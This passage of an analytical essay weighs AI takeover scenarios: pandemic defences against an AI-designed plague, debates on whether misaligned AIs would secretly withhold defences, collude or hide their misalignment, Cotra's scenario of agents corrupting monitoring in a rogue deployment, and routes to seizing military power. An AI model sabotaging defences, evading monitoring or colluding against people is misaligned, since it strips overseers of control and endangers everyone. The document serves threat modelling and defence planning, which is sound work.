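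In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin estimates how much three defences could reduce transmission of an airborne disease. Cleaner air, from filters, ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet light, would cut transmission to a quarter. Tests that alert people soon after infection, in time to quarantine, would cut it to a third. Strengthening the immune defences in people's airways would cut it by another factor of 1.5. Together, the defences would reduce transmission by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5), bringing a disease with an R0 of 15 down to an R of about 0.83, too low for the disease to keep spreading. He presents these figures as rough and expects better technology to improve on them.

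Buterin's estimate for air is reasonable for a single room. Patel and colleagues recommend tools that provide 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour in every vital workplace. In their model, the amount of pathogen in the air settles at a level inversely proportional to the rate at which it disappears. If a room already removes pathogens at a rate of one air change per hour, adding 2.5 raises the rate to 3.5 and divides the level by 3.5, which is close to Buterin's 4.

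But the 18-fold reduction applies only where people have the defences. Let *c* be the share of transmission occasions that they cover, meaning the occasions on which one person would otherwise have infected another. Then

R = R0 × [(1 − c) + c/18].

With an R0 of 15 and half of those occasions covered, R is 15 × (0.5 + 0.028), or about 7.9. To get R below 1, the share covered, *c*, must exceed (1 − 1/15) × 18/17, or about 99 per cent.

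The table also includes an estimate of how many people would never catch the disease. In the standard model of an epidemic that runs its course, the share *s* who are never infected satisfies s = e^(−R(1 − s)).

| Share of transmission occasions covered | R, if R0 is 15 | People who never catch it, out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | about 2,500 |
| 50% | 7.9 | about 3 million |
| 80% | 3.7 | about 230 million |
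| 90% | 2.3 | about 1.2 billion |
| 95% | 1.5 | about 3.2 billion |
| 99% | 0.98 | nearly everyone |

These figures assume that the effects of the three defences multiply, that people have either all of the defences or none, and that nobody changes their behaviour as others die. They also assume that everyone mixes with everyone else, which makes the numbers in the last column too low for any real population with remote villages and ships at sea. If each defence independently covered half of all occasions, instead of people having all or none, R would be 5.2 rather than 7.9.

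Better technology can't make up for poor coverage. Defences that blocked transmission completely on half of the occasions would still leave R at 7.5. Filters in offices and schools do little for a family at home or two friends talking face to face, so covering 99 per cent of occasions would be extremely difficult. A disease with an R0 of 3 would be much easier to stop, because people would need to cover only about 71 per cent of occasions.

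At 90 per cent coverage, the disease still spreads, but more than a billion people never catch it, so Buterin has a strong case that a single pathogen would fail to kill everyone. (The attack in *AI 2027* uses a dozen pathogens at once, and somebody who escapes one might catch another.) His case is weaker against an attack meant to disable resistance, because about 7 billion people do catch the disease, and if it is highly lethal, few countries could keep functioning.

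Slowing an outbreak also gives more time for a vaccine. If each case infects others after a fixed interval, covering half of the occasions means that an outbreak in its early stages takes about 30 per cent longer to reach a given size. Covering 90 per cent makes it take more than three times as long.

### The state of biological defence in 2025 and 2026

Patel and colleagues calculated how much time people would have with the defences of 2025. They chose a pathogen that kills everyone it infects, and said they weren't confident that anything like it could exist. They assumed an almost ideal response, in which governments act immediately after the first death, the public stays at home, no vital worker misses work out of fear, and everyone has a vaccine within 130 days.

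Even so, half of the vital workers catch the disease by day 79. The researchers used the rate of spread in China's Hubei province after the January 2020 lockdown, when cases doubled every 3.43 days. At that rate, going from one infected worker to 8 million takes about 23 doublings, or about 79 days. The vaccine arrives about seven weeks too late. An attack that began with many infections would leave even less time.

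In the same calculation, if extra defences slowed the doubling time to about 5.7 days, the vaccine would arrive before half of the vital workers had caught the disease. The defences also don't have to cover the whole population. Patel and colleagues recommend stockpiling reusable rubber respirators for vital workers and cleaning the air in their workplaces. They conclude that physical defences against their scenarios are plausible, and that individual governments could afford the necessary investments.

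Governments had made only a modest start on this by 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* counts about 540 million disposable N95 masks in the American national stockpile as of 2022, or about 11 for each of the 50 million or so essential workers in its broader count. At one mask a day, these would last less than two weeks, while Patel's team allow 130 days for a vaccine. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) warns that disposable N95s would not be enough to protect indoor workers from a disease that spread like measles. Patel and colleagues write that techniques for cleaning the air in occupied buildings are not yet widely used.

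Early detection has made more progress, but from a low base. An engineered pathogen might be new to science, and a test for known viruses could miss it, so researchers sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything suspicious. Patel's team recommend sequencing 145 billion fragments, or "reads", every day from the wastewater of ten major international airports to detect a pathogen that spreads silently. SecureBio Detection (2026), a group that monitors American wastewater with partners in a network called CASPER, reported in March that the network had released 1.3 trillion reads in total. That is about nine days' worth at the recommended rate. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* puts the network's routine output at billions of reads a week.

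CASPER has shown that the method can work. It once detected a single case of measles in a sewer system that serves more than a million people, although the group doesn't know how many cases it missed. Its fastest warning came seven days after sampling, and it thinks it could cut this to five days, or to three with aggressive investment. If cases double every 3.43 days, an outbreak quadruples in a week. A warning after seven days is still much better than waiting for people to fall ill, but Buterin's threefold reduction depends on individuals learning within hours that they are infected.

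Vaccines are also some way from meeting the assumed timetable. The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. In August 2026, CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, was still asking how civilian and military bodies could turn this shared goal into action (*Realising the 100 Days Mission*, 2026).

Prevention has gaps too. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) judged in July that screening DNA orders was increasingly insufficient because it can miss sequences designed with AI. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and others had signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening. No federal rule in the United States required developers to test their AI models for biological risk before releasing them. The Commission also expected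 AI to help defenders by spotting unusual patterns of disease and speeding up the design of treatments. SecureBio Detection already uses AI models to check suspicious reads, which has cut its human reviewers' work by about 80 per cent.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, called Viral Uplift, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop. Their policy advice depended heavily on whether they thought AI merely made existing biological threats worse or changed the problem altogether. They also weighed restricting AI models against pursuing the people who might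 misuse them.

The exercises dealt with human misuse and an accident, so we can learn little from them about an AI that is itself the attacker and might interfere with the response. But early warning would be useful in either case, and in March 2026 CASPER's operators were still trying to raise money to make its warnings faster.

### An AI that depends on the people it attacks

Alexander expects an AI to wait for automation because of the fourth item on RAND's list, the difficulty of surviving without human maintainers. RAND's team likewise wrote that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure on which AI currently depends "would almost certainly shut down". Many of the people who maintain that infrastructure are among the vital workers Patel and colleagues want to protect.

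The difficulty is greatest for an attack meant to break organised resistance. If the disease incapacitates most power-station engineers, nobody can mount a coordinated search for the AI, but the AI also loses its power supply. If the disease leaves enough engineers to keep the grid running, it probably also leaves enough officials and scientists to investigate.

An AI might try to avoid this problem by sparing the workers it needs. Sable does something similar with its cures, but it needs people to keep believing that it is helping them. If doctors traced the plague to Sable, the engineers it relies on could cut its power.

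The AI might instead prepare a small site with its own power supply and a store of spare parts, much like the headquarters in Karnofsky's essay. Such a site could perhaps keep running for some years after the grid failed. However, finding and killing isolated survivors would take far more equipment, and the AI would need some way to make new chips before its old ones failed.

The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could hire people instead of using the capable robots that RAND expected it to need. Hired people could act for it in the physical world, but they couldn't replace its human maintainers after a plague that killed both groups.

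Dependence on human maintainers doesn't protect people in *AI 2027*, because Consensus-1 attacks only after robots have taken over the factories and power plants. The robots can do all the maintenance it needs, so it loses nothing by killing the human workers. The dependence argument is therefore strongest today and weakens as companies and governments automate the industries that supply electricity and computers.

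An AI's dependence on people to keep it running also doesn't protect them if the AI misjudges its position or doesn't care whether it survives. An overconfident AI like those in titotal's simulation could release a pathogen too early, kill an enormous number of people and then shut down when the power failed.

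## Whether human defences would advance along with the AI

RAND's calculations use the filters, tests and vaccines of 2025, but the attack in *AI 2027* comes in mid-2030. By then the scenario's AIs have spent more than two years inventing things at a superhuman pace. Buterin mainly objects that the people under attack in the scenario seem to have none of those inventions.

### Buterin's argument

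In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin leaves aside whether AI will improve that fast and whether a superintelligence would be dangerous by default. He takes the timeline as given and objects to the ending:

1. *AI 2027* gives its leading AI enormous technological gains. Even in the ending where everyone dies, cancer and ageing are cured and mind uploading is available by 2029.
2. People defending themselves would share in gains of that size.
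3. So the scenario can't consistently leave their defences about where they were in 2025.
4. If their defences improve too, a quick and complete victory for the AI is unlikely.

Buterin supports premise 2 by arguing that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters into buildings. He concedes that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world, but the scenario assumes more advanced technology. He finds it implausible that a civilisation that cured ageing in 2029 would have no wearable device to make and inject antidotes on the spot in 2030.

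Premise 1 is a description of the scenario. Premise 2 is harder to defend, because an invention can exist without being available to the people who would use it against the AI. For example, patients might be able to buy a cure for cancer while the AI that designed it decides what else gets designed.

### Three preconditions and a deterrent

Buterin says his defences would save more than a small community of hobbyists only under three conditions:

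- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and they aren't all puppets of the leading AI.
- The leading AI can't hack every country's or city's defences at once.
- The leading AI doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defence.

He thinks local control is uncertain, since governments will have to rebuild their security for the AI era and could either depend on one contractor or combine local and open-source technology. He spends most of his effort on the other two conditions, which pessimists often treat as hopeless.

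On hacking, Buterin accepts that if only the attacker has a superhuman bug finder, the attacker will find plenty of bugs. But if everyone has one, developers can run it on their own code before releasing it, so he expects defenders to win in the long run. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write code without serious flaws, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a good argument that such AIs could write secure code, but it doesn't show that they would do so for humans.

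To counter persuasion, he wants people to have more varied sources of information and an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them. A super-persuader would then face a person helped by a slightly weaker AI. The scenario's timetable is too short to equip everybody, but he thinks equipping the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions may be enough.

The defences wouldn't have to work perfectly. Buterin claims that if an attack would probably fail at least partly, an AI that already holds a powerful position might never try it. Suppose the AI values total victory at 1, defeat at 0 and its present position at *w*. Attacking is worthwhile only if its chance of victory is greater than *w*. An AI that values its position at 0.9 would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of winning, so fairly weak defences could deter it. An AI that expects its developer to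 replace it next month has a *w* near zero, so hardly any defence would deter it.

The calculation assumes that the AI loses everything if its attack fails. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong post that answers Buterin's essay passage by passage, gives a reason to doubt this. He agrees that Buterin's preconditions could prevent a sudden total defeat, but not that they would let people win the war that followed. Even if France had a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, it would still have to beat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. If survivors can't hit back, the AI loses little from an attack that only partly succeeds, so filters and secure networks are not enough to deter it.

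Kokotajlo also admits that a real takeover would probably be messier than the scenario's bioweapon attack, which he and his co-authors kept simple partly to save words. He still thinks people would lose, because by that stage the AI would be more skilled than they are and in a stronger position.

### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo sees no contradiction in the scenario. As he imagines it, the leading companies and their AIs spend 2028 buying up, partnering with or crushing their competitors. The misaligned American and Chinese AIs develop nearly all of the wonderful technologies that appear in 2028 and 2029. Nobody else could develop Buterin's wearable device, and those AIs would sabotage it if it threatened their plans.

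This answers the charge of inconsistency, but Kokotajlo acknowledges that the race ending doesn't describe the mergers, so Buterin had found a real omission. Once Kokotajlo adds them, the mergers prevent the defences from being developed, and the scenario depends on whether regulators and rival companies would let two developers absorb everyone else.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made a similar reply in the same discussion. He wrote that all the defensive technologies would come from AI, and in the scenario all the best AIs belong to one coalition. If a defence would block their takeover, those AIs could fail to develop it or develop a poor version. He thought the outcome Buterin described would require many more independent powers. Even hundreds of AI companies might not be independent enough, because they would all train their models with similar methods on similar data.

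Yudkowsky, who said he hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that people build defences in time, even without sabotage. He asked where to find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even after Covid, governments hadn't shut down the laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in fast defences.

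Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree about which kind of defence to rely on. Buterin wants to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves, because a powerful AI could take over any central surveillance system and use it for attack. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is preferable where it works. But he points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since it isn't feasible to put everyone in body armour. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that safety depends on the most powerful AIs being trustworthy.

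### Whether anyone would notice the sabotage

An AI that holds back a defence risks making people wonder why it failed at something it should be able to do. Tom Davidson, who researches AI takeoff, pressed Kokotajlo on this. Suppose OpenBrain's employees ask an early model, Agent-1, for the 50 most promising defensive projects, and separately ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts have a great idea that the model missed, that is some evidence of sabotage. The company could then train the model not to hold back, which might also remove its misalignment.

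Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to OpenAI. If its leaders really cared about preventing a concentration of power, he wrote, they would be designing better ways to govern AI companies and lobbying to make them compulsory. They mostly aren't, and this hasn't led to a crisis, because it isn't obvious to everyone that they should. A misaligned AI could likewise fund impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. Some employees would conclude that it was evil but couldn't persuade enough of the others.

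Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher in the discussion, thought the analogy understated the employees' power. OpenAI can ignore a few non-profits, but it would have trouble ignoring the government and most of civil society together, and a company's power over its own model is closer to the second case. A company can also retrain its model, which the public can't do to OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company united in its suspicion of the AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and a few junior staff who didn't.

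Davidson's test would work best early on. Human experts can spot what Agent-1 missed because they know about as much as it does, but they couldn't name an idea that Agent-5 was withholding. Davidson thought OpenBrain was unlikely to go to so much trouble. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's co-authors, pointed out that the AI also has to stop people from discovering how to tell whether an AI is misaligned. If it has worked out a method for itself, it may have to hide it for a long time. He thought a full superintelligence could probably manage that, but that it might significantly constrain an AI only somewhat better than people.

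### Rivals close behind the leader

An honest rival AI, if it were good enough, could build the defences that the leading AI withholds. Kokotajlo agrees that such a rival could foil any particular plan of attack, but fears that it could not overcome a six-month lead. Davidson replies that being six months behind seems fine when both a takeover and the physical defences take years to roll out.

They may both be right, but about different attacks. If the leader needs 24 months to build its robots and the rival's AI is 6 months behind, the rival has 18 months to install defences. If the leader needs only 6 months, the rival has no time. A six-month lead matters much more for hacking and lobbying, which don't require factories, and the leader could use it to undermine the rival before any robots exist.

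Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would still need a trustworthy AI, and he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. The companies with trustworthy AIs, which would be the most useful for defence, would therefore tend to fall behind.

Adding companies helps less if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose four companies each have a 20 per cent chance of producing a trustworthy AI. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59 per cent (1 − 0.8⁴). If they all succeed or fail together because they use similar methods, as Demski fears, the chance stays at 20 per cent.

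If all the AIs are misaligned, they might not check one another. Finnveden expects them to be motivated and able to cooperate against people and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they wouldn't side with people instead, since any one of them could report the others for a reward. People could back their promises with courts and contracts, while AIs planning a coup would have only each other's word. He compared the AIs to revolutionaries who turn on one another after overthrowing the law.

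Finnveden favoured offering such deals but didn't want to rely on them. He doubted that people would credibly offer AIs a large share of future resources, and thought that once AIs passed some level of ability, people couldn't judge which one was telling the truth. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that no deal with a superintelligence could be real, because people couldn't enforce it. Davidson answered that a few people could make an offer without waiting for all of humanity, and that some AIs might be satisfied with quite little.

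The possibility of an informer would at least force the conspirators to avoid anything the informer could easily prove, such as copying a model's weights to an outside server. This should hamper AIs near human level much more than AIs whose plans no person could follow.

Buterin and his critics agree on more than their argument suggests. His defences need a trustworthy AI that is near the frontier, outside the leader's control, and available early enough for people to install what it designs. He writes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, and Kokotajlo agrees that a capable and honest rival could defend people. They disagree about how likely such a rival is, but their agreement that it could help explains why Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about treating a single dominant AI as the only path forward.

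By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had separately discovered weaknesses in widely used cryptography within the same few months, so at least two companies had comparable abilities in one dangerous field. This is an encouraging sign that rivals can keep up with the leader, but it is not evidence that either company's models are trustworthy.

### Software that people can check

People need a trustworthy AI less when they can check an untrusted one's work. Software is the best example, because an AI can supply a formal proof that a program always has some property, such as never writing outside its own memory. A proof checker, which is a much smaller program, then checks every step. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if the AI makes things up, because the checker will reject any invalid proof (Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*). The same should hold if the AI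 lies, unless it finds a flaw in the checker.

Mathematicians already depend on software to check proofs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of code in the language Lean, far more than anyone could read. Lean's developers ran its checker and expressed "full confidence" in the result. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written its checker in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Ruthenis still expects a superintelligence to exploit bugs in proof checkers, or weaknesses in the people who read the results.

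A checker also can't reveal a proof that an AI keeps to itself, as Sable does with the Riemann hypothesis. It therefore catches only one of the two kinds of sabotage that Demski describes, since it can detect poor work but not work that is withheld. An AI may also prove the wrong thing. Someone has to write down exactly how an application should behave before the AI can verify it, as the journalist Cade Metz explains (Metz, in *Cyber Defence*), and designers can't anticipate everything that users will do. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* adds that an AI's formal description of a system can be correct and yet very hard to prove anything about. An AI that wanted to stall could supply such descriptions without saying anything false.

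In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported proofs about 123 open-source libraries, work that would once have taken experts years. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from existing "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications, then proved that the programs would never crash or misuse memory when started from any of 239 entry points. A separate tool, Rocq, checked the proofs. Claude also repaired bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired code. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software").

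EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees cover only inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux. They also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, so they don't show that the libraries are secure in general. Buterin's hope that an AI could make critical code provably safe looks much more realistic than when he wrote in July 2025, but nobody has yet proved the code that runs a power grid safe.

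Defenders may have another advantage in knowing what their own software is meant to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 old bugs, each of which broke a rule that the program's design depended on. Claude Mythos 5 rediscovered 11 of them by reviewing the faulty code alone, and 20 when the researchers also supplied the rule. Developers can give their AI such rules, which an attacker usually has to work out.

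The models are quickly getting better at finding bugs. Without being told the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The newer models may have remembered some of them from training, but on the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 still found none and Mythos 5.2 found five. The researchers also found a new flaw in Caliptra, the sort of hardware that Buterin's plan depends on. Caliptra is supposed to make sure a chip runs only genuine firmware, but the flaw could have let the chip run unverified code.

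Finding a bug protects nobody until someone fixes it, and fixing has gone much more slowly. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, gives security teams access to its Mythos models so that they can find flaws before attackers do. By May the people who maintain open-source software had become a bottleneck, and Anthropic called the gap between finding and fixing a major challenge (Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026)). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives counts for early November:

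| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public register | 7,349 |
| Confirmed as real and distinct | 5,276 |
| Publicly fixed | 217 |

Some fixes may not be public yet, because researchers usually keep new flaws private for about 90 days or until a patch is ready. But between September and November the register grew by 4,613 findings, and only 15 more were marked as fixed. Many reports also waste the maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 of those weren't vulnerabilities.

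Attackers can exploit a software flaw before its maintainers fix it. Metz writes that leading AI systems can now find and exploit flaws "with stunning speed", and that the internet faces its biggest cybersecurity threat in decades.

So far, AI has helped people find flaws much faster than they can fix them. That supports Yudkowsky's pessimism more than Buterin's optimism, at least for software already in use. Buterin can reply that AI will soon write and install the fixes too. If it does, people will have to decide how far to let an AI change the systems that keep them alive, and will want to check its changes.

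### Weaknesses in cryptography

A leading AI might also get past good code by breaking the mathematics it relies on. In a joint statement of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

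The post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency, are an exception to Yudkowsky's claim that people rarely build defences in advance. NIST began looking for new methods in 2016 because a future quantum computer could break the older ones, though no such computer existed. It published the first finished standards in 2024. They turned out to help against a different danger as well, since the weaknesses don't affect them.

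Installing the new methods is again the slow part. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Organisations with older equipment and fewer engineers will probably take longer, and the attack can succeed if even one important organisation hasn't finished.

In this case people learned of the weaknesses before anyone is known to have exploited them. A misaligned AI that found them while working unsupervised would have no reason to tell its developer. Scott Alexander's example of an AI that breaks the password protection on every robot's self-destruct switch sounds less far-fetched after these discoveries, though a switch that uses the new standards wouldn't have these particular weaknesses.

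### Persuasion

Buterin's precondition about information would fail if an AI could talk people out of defending themselves. In text, AI is already more persuasive than very good human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.

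The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. Coaching from the same AI didn't significantly improve their results. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders. In a separate test with real money, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

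The AI won mainly by saying more. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when the claims were false.

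The AI's influence mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. In an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people from the donation test another chance to donate about four and a half months later, and could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the fundraisers.

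These results suggest that a single conversation with present AI is unlikely to talk a whole population out of its defences for long. A future AI might be much more persuasive, and might talk to the same people every day for years. But a takeover may require only a few people to change their minds briefly. In *AI 2027*, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. If persuasion swung a vote like that, it would matter little that the effect later faded. It is unknown whether officials with their own advisers can be persuaded as easily as paid survey participants.

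Buterin's proposal to give such officials an AI of their own fits the evidence about how fast AIs make claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, more than two a minute. Nobody could look these up while chatting, but another AI could. Some protection may be simpler to provide, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a benefit from a little instruction. Kokotajlo doubts that officials in his scenario could get a suitable adviser. The only AIs there that are good enough to check OpenBrain's come from OpenBrain itself or from its Chinese competitor, whose AI is also misaligned and which American leaders wouldn't trust anyway. In 2026 an official can still ask a rival company's model for a second opinion.

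## Scenarios in which people hand over control first

A handover is the voluntary transfer of economic, political or military functions from people to AI systems. An official who asks an AI's opinion before every decision has already handed over part of the job. If the transfer went far enough, an AI could take control just by behaving well while people gave it the factories, the government's staff work and the army. It wouldn't need nanomachines, a secret factory or a plague.

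Writers who rely on this scenario can accept the critics' points that building things takes years, that a plague would cut off the AI's electricity, and that a plan with many hidden steps would probably be discovered. They still have to show that people would hand over that much control and couldn't take it back.

### Alexander's waiting AI

The waiting AI that Scott Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten starts as an ordinary commercial product, perhaps a later version of Claude or GPT. The takeover then goes roughly like this:

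1. A company releases the AI, which spreads through the economy as today's models have, only further.
2. It takes most jobs. The people still working, whom Alexander imagines as senators and priests, let an AI adviser do most of the real work.
3. Armies replace soldiers with drones, and factories replace workers with robots.
4. The robots build more robots under a superintelligence's supervision.
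5. Automated mines, lorries and factories keep the datacentres supplied. The AI can now kill everyone without losing its own electricity.

Competition explains the first three steps fairly well. The developer worries about China, the factory owner wants quick workers who don't join unions, and each army is afraid of sending soldiers against the other side's drones. None of them has to trust the AI very much. The last two steps require more trust, because people have to put one AI, or several that would cooperate, in charge of mines, factories and weapons, and keep no large force that works without it. Alexander gives less of a reason why people would do this.

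Hardly any of this is secret, since people order the robots themselves and the AI has to hide only what it wants.

Alexander raises several objections himself. There would be many AIs, and people might bargain with some of them against the others. A country could refuse to automate its army. Nuclear submarines could threaten to destroy the datacentres if an AI released a plague. He answers these objections together, arguing that people's control would have to succeed every time, for as long as humanity exists, while the AI has to win only once. He therefore wants a pause until developers know how to make an AI that doesn't want to kill anyone. That asymmetry is real after a handover, but before one, a bad mistake by the AI could ruin its chances, since its developer can still retrain or replace it.

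### Cotra's route through an AI company

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who helped investigate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, describes a scenario that begins inside the company that makes the AI. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a group of agents sets up a "rogue deployment", copies that run on the company's computers outside its control. The agents weaken the security and monitoring systems that might find them. As the company trains better models, the agents recruit them and try to make sure they share the group's aims. Meanwhile the company delegates more and more of its work to AI, including the development of the next AI, until the group effectively runs the company. If governments and armies depend on the company's systems by then, the group can seize "hard power", the ability to compel people by force.

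Cotra wrote in August that agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. She called the rest plausible and gave no date for it.

This route needs many more hidden steps than Alexander's, so exposure is a bigger danger. It also requires a different kind of trust, since the company has to trust monitoring that the agents have corrupted, and governments have to trust the company.

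Another of her essays, *Could a company overpower nations* (Planned Obsolescence), explains why governments might come to depend on AI even if they were wary of it. Police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Similarly, if AI finds software flaws faster than people can fix them, defenders need AI to fix them, and if AI makes fraud faster and subtler, auditors need AI to spot it. Eventually every army needs AI to defend against other armies' AI, and a general who distrusts the system keeps using it because going without it seems worse.

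The car comparison supports only part of this argument. It shows that rivals can force people to use a technology. But police cars don't choose where to go, and a department can buy another make. A government could need AI as badly as police need cars and still keep it in narrow jobs under human command.

Most of Cotra's steps happen inside a company, and only the last requires governments to depend on it. If the army still works without AI, soldiers can occupy the datacentres and cut the power once somebody discovers the group. How soon armies will come to depend on AI therefore matters a great deal, particularly to people like Paul Christiano who think AI could overthrow a government within a year. No large army will have replaced its soldiers by then, so an attack that soon would have to rely on other advantages, such as the hacking, politics, persuasion and new weapons that Christiano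 discusses in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

### Steckler's three ways to gain military power

Jake Steckler, a researcher at the think tank GovAI and a former US Army aviation officer, doubts the last step. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, takes escaped agents and hacked companies seriously, but doesn't regard them as the early stages of a military overthrow. He thinks an AI would need some combination of three things:

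- **Seizing weapons.** It takes control of equipment that the armed forces already have, most likely drones they have let AI run.
- **Building weapons.** It makes its own, using automated factories or people it has persuaded to help.
- **Making armies stand down.** It threatens, extorts or cajoles leaders into ordering their forces not to fight, or gains control of something so dangerous, such as the nuclear arsenal, that nobody dares to.

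Steckler's most concrete argument is that AI would struggle to seize American weapons. The American armed forces have more than 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, in about 80 countries and territories. People operate most of their equipment, guard it and keep it off the internet. As one of hundreds of company commanders, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says AI agents with total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of it. To become vulnerable, the military would have to replace much of its equipment with systems that don't exist yet.

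Building weapons would run into physical bottlenecks that take a long time to clear, and Steckler expects the world to grow more alert to AI in the meantime. Alexander expects years of good behaviour by AI to make people less alert. Neither can cite a comparable case. A string of frightening incidents would support Steckler's prediction, while a decade without them would support Alexander's.

His inventory of helicopters and rifles gives less protection against an order to stand down. An AI wouldn't need to break into an armoury if it could mislead the people who command the troops, and it would only need to be their adviser to do that. Thousands of officers would still have to obey an order that might look like treason. To threaten a nuclear strike, the AI would also have to get past rules meant to keep nuclear decisions with humans. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans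 Might* cites an American defence act for 2025 that calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and a 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should never have authority to launch. The article also concedes that governments could change or ignore such laws.

### Eight barriers to a military handover

Steckler's doubts draw on his longer study for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). He identified eight kinds of barrier between the American military and large numbers of autonomous drones, and considered what would happen to those barriers in a total war with a rival as strong as China.

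| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on a small device perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as helpers for helicopter pilots | Gives way once the consequences are plain |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Speeds up |
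| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer says drones cost 100 times more to build without Chinese parts | Shortages of batteries, rare earths and older chips persist |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout helicopter drone flew a year after its 2012 contract, but the Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019 | Speeds up, with a minimum standard of safety |
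| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain delayed an AI update while fighting the Houthis, unsure about using it in combat | Stays complex however urgent the need |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some steps speed up, but commanders keep authority over force |

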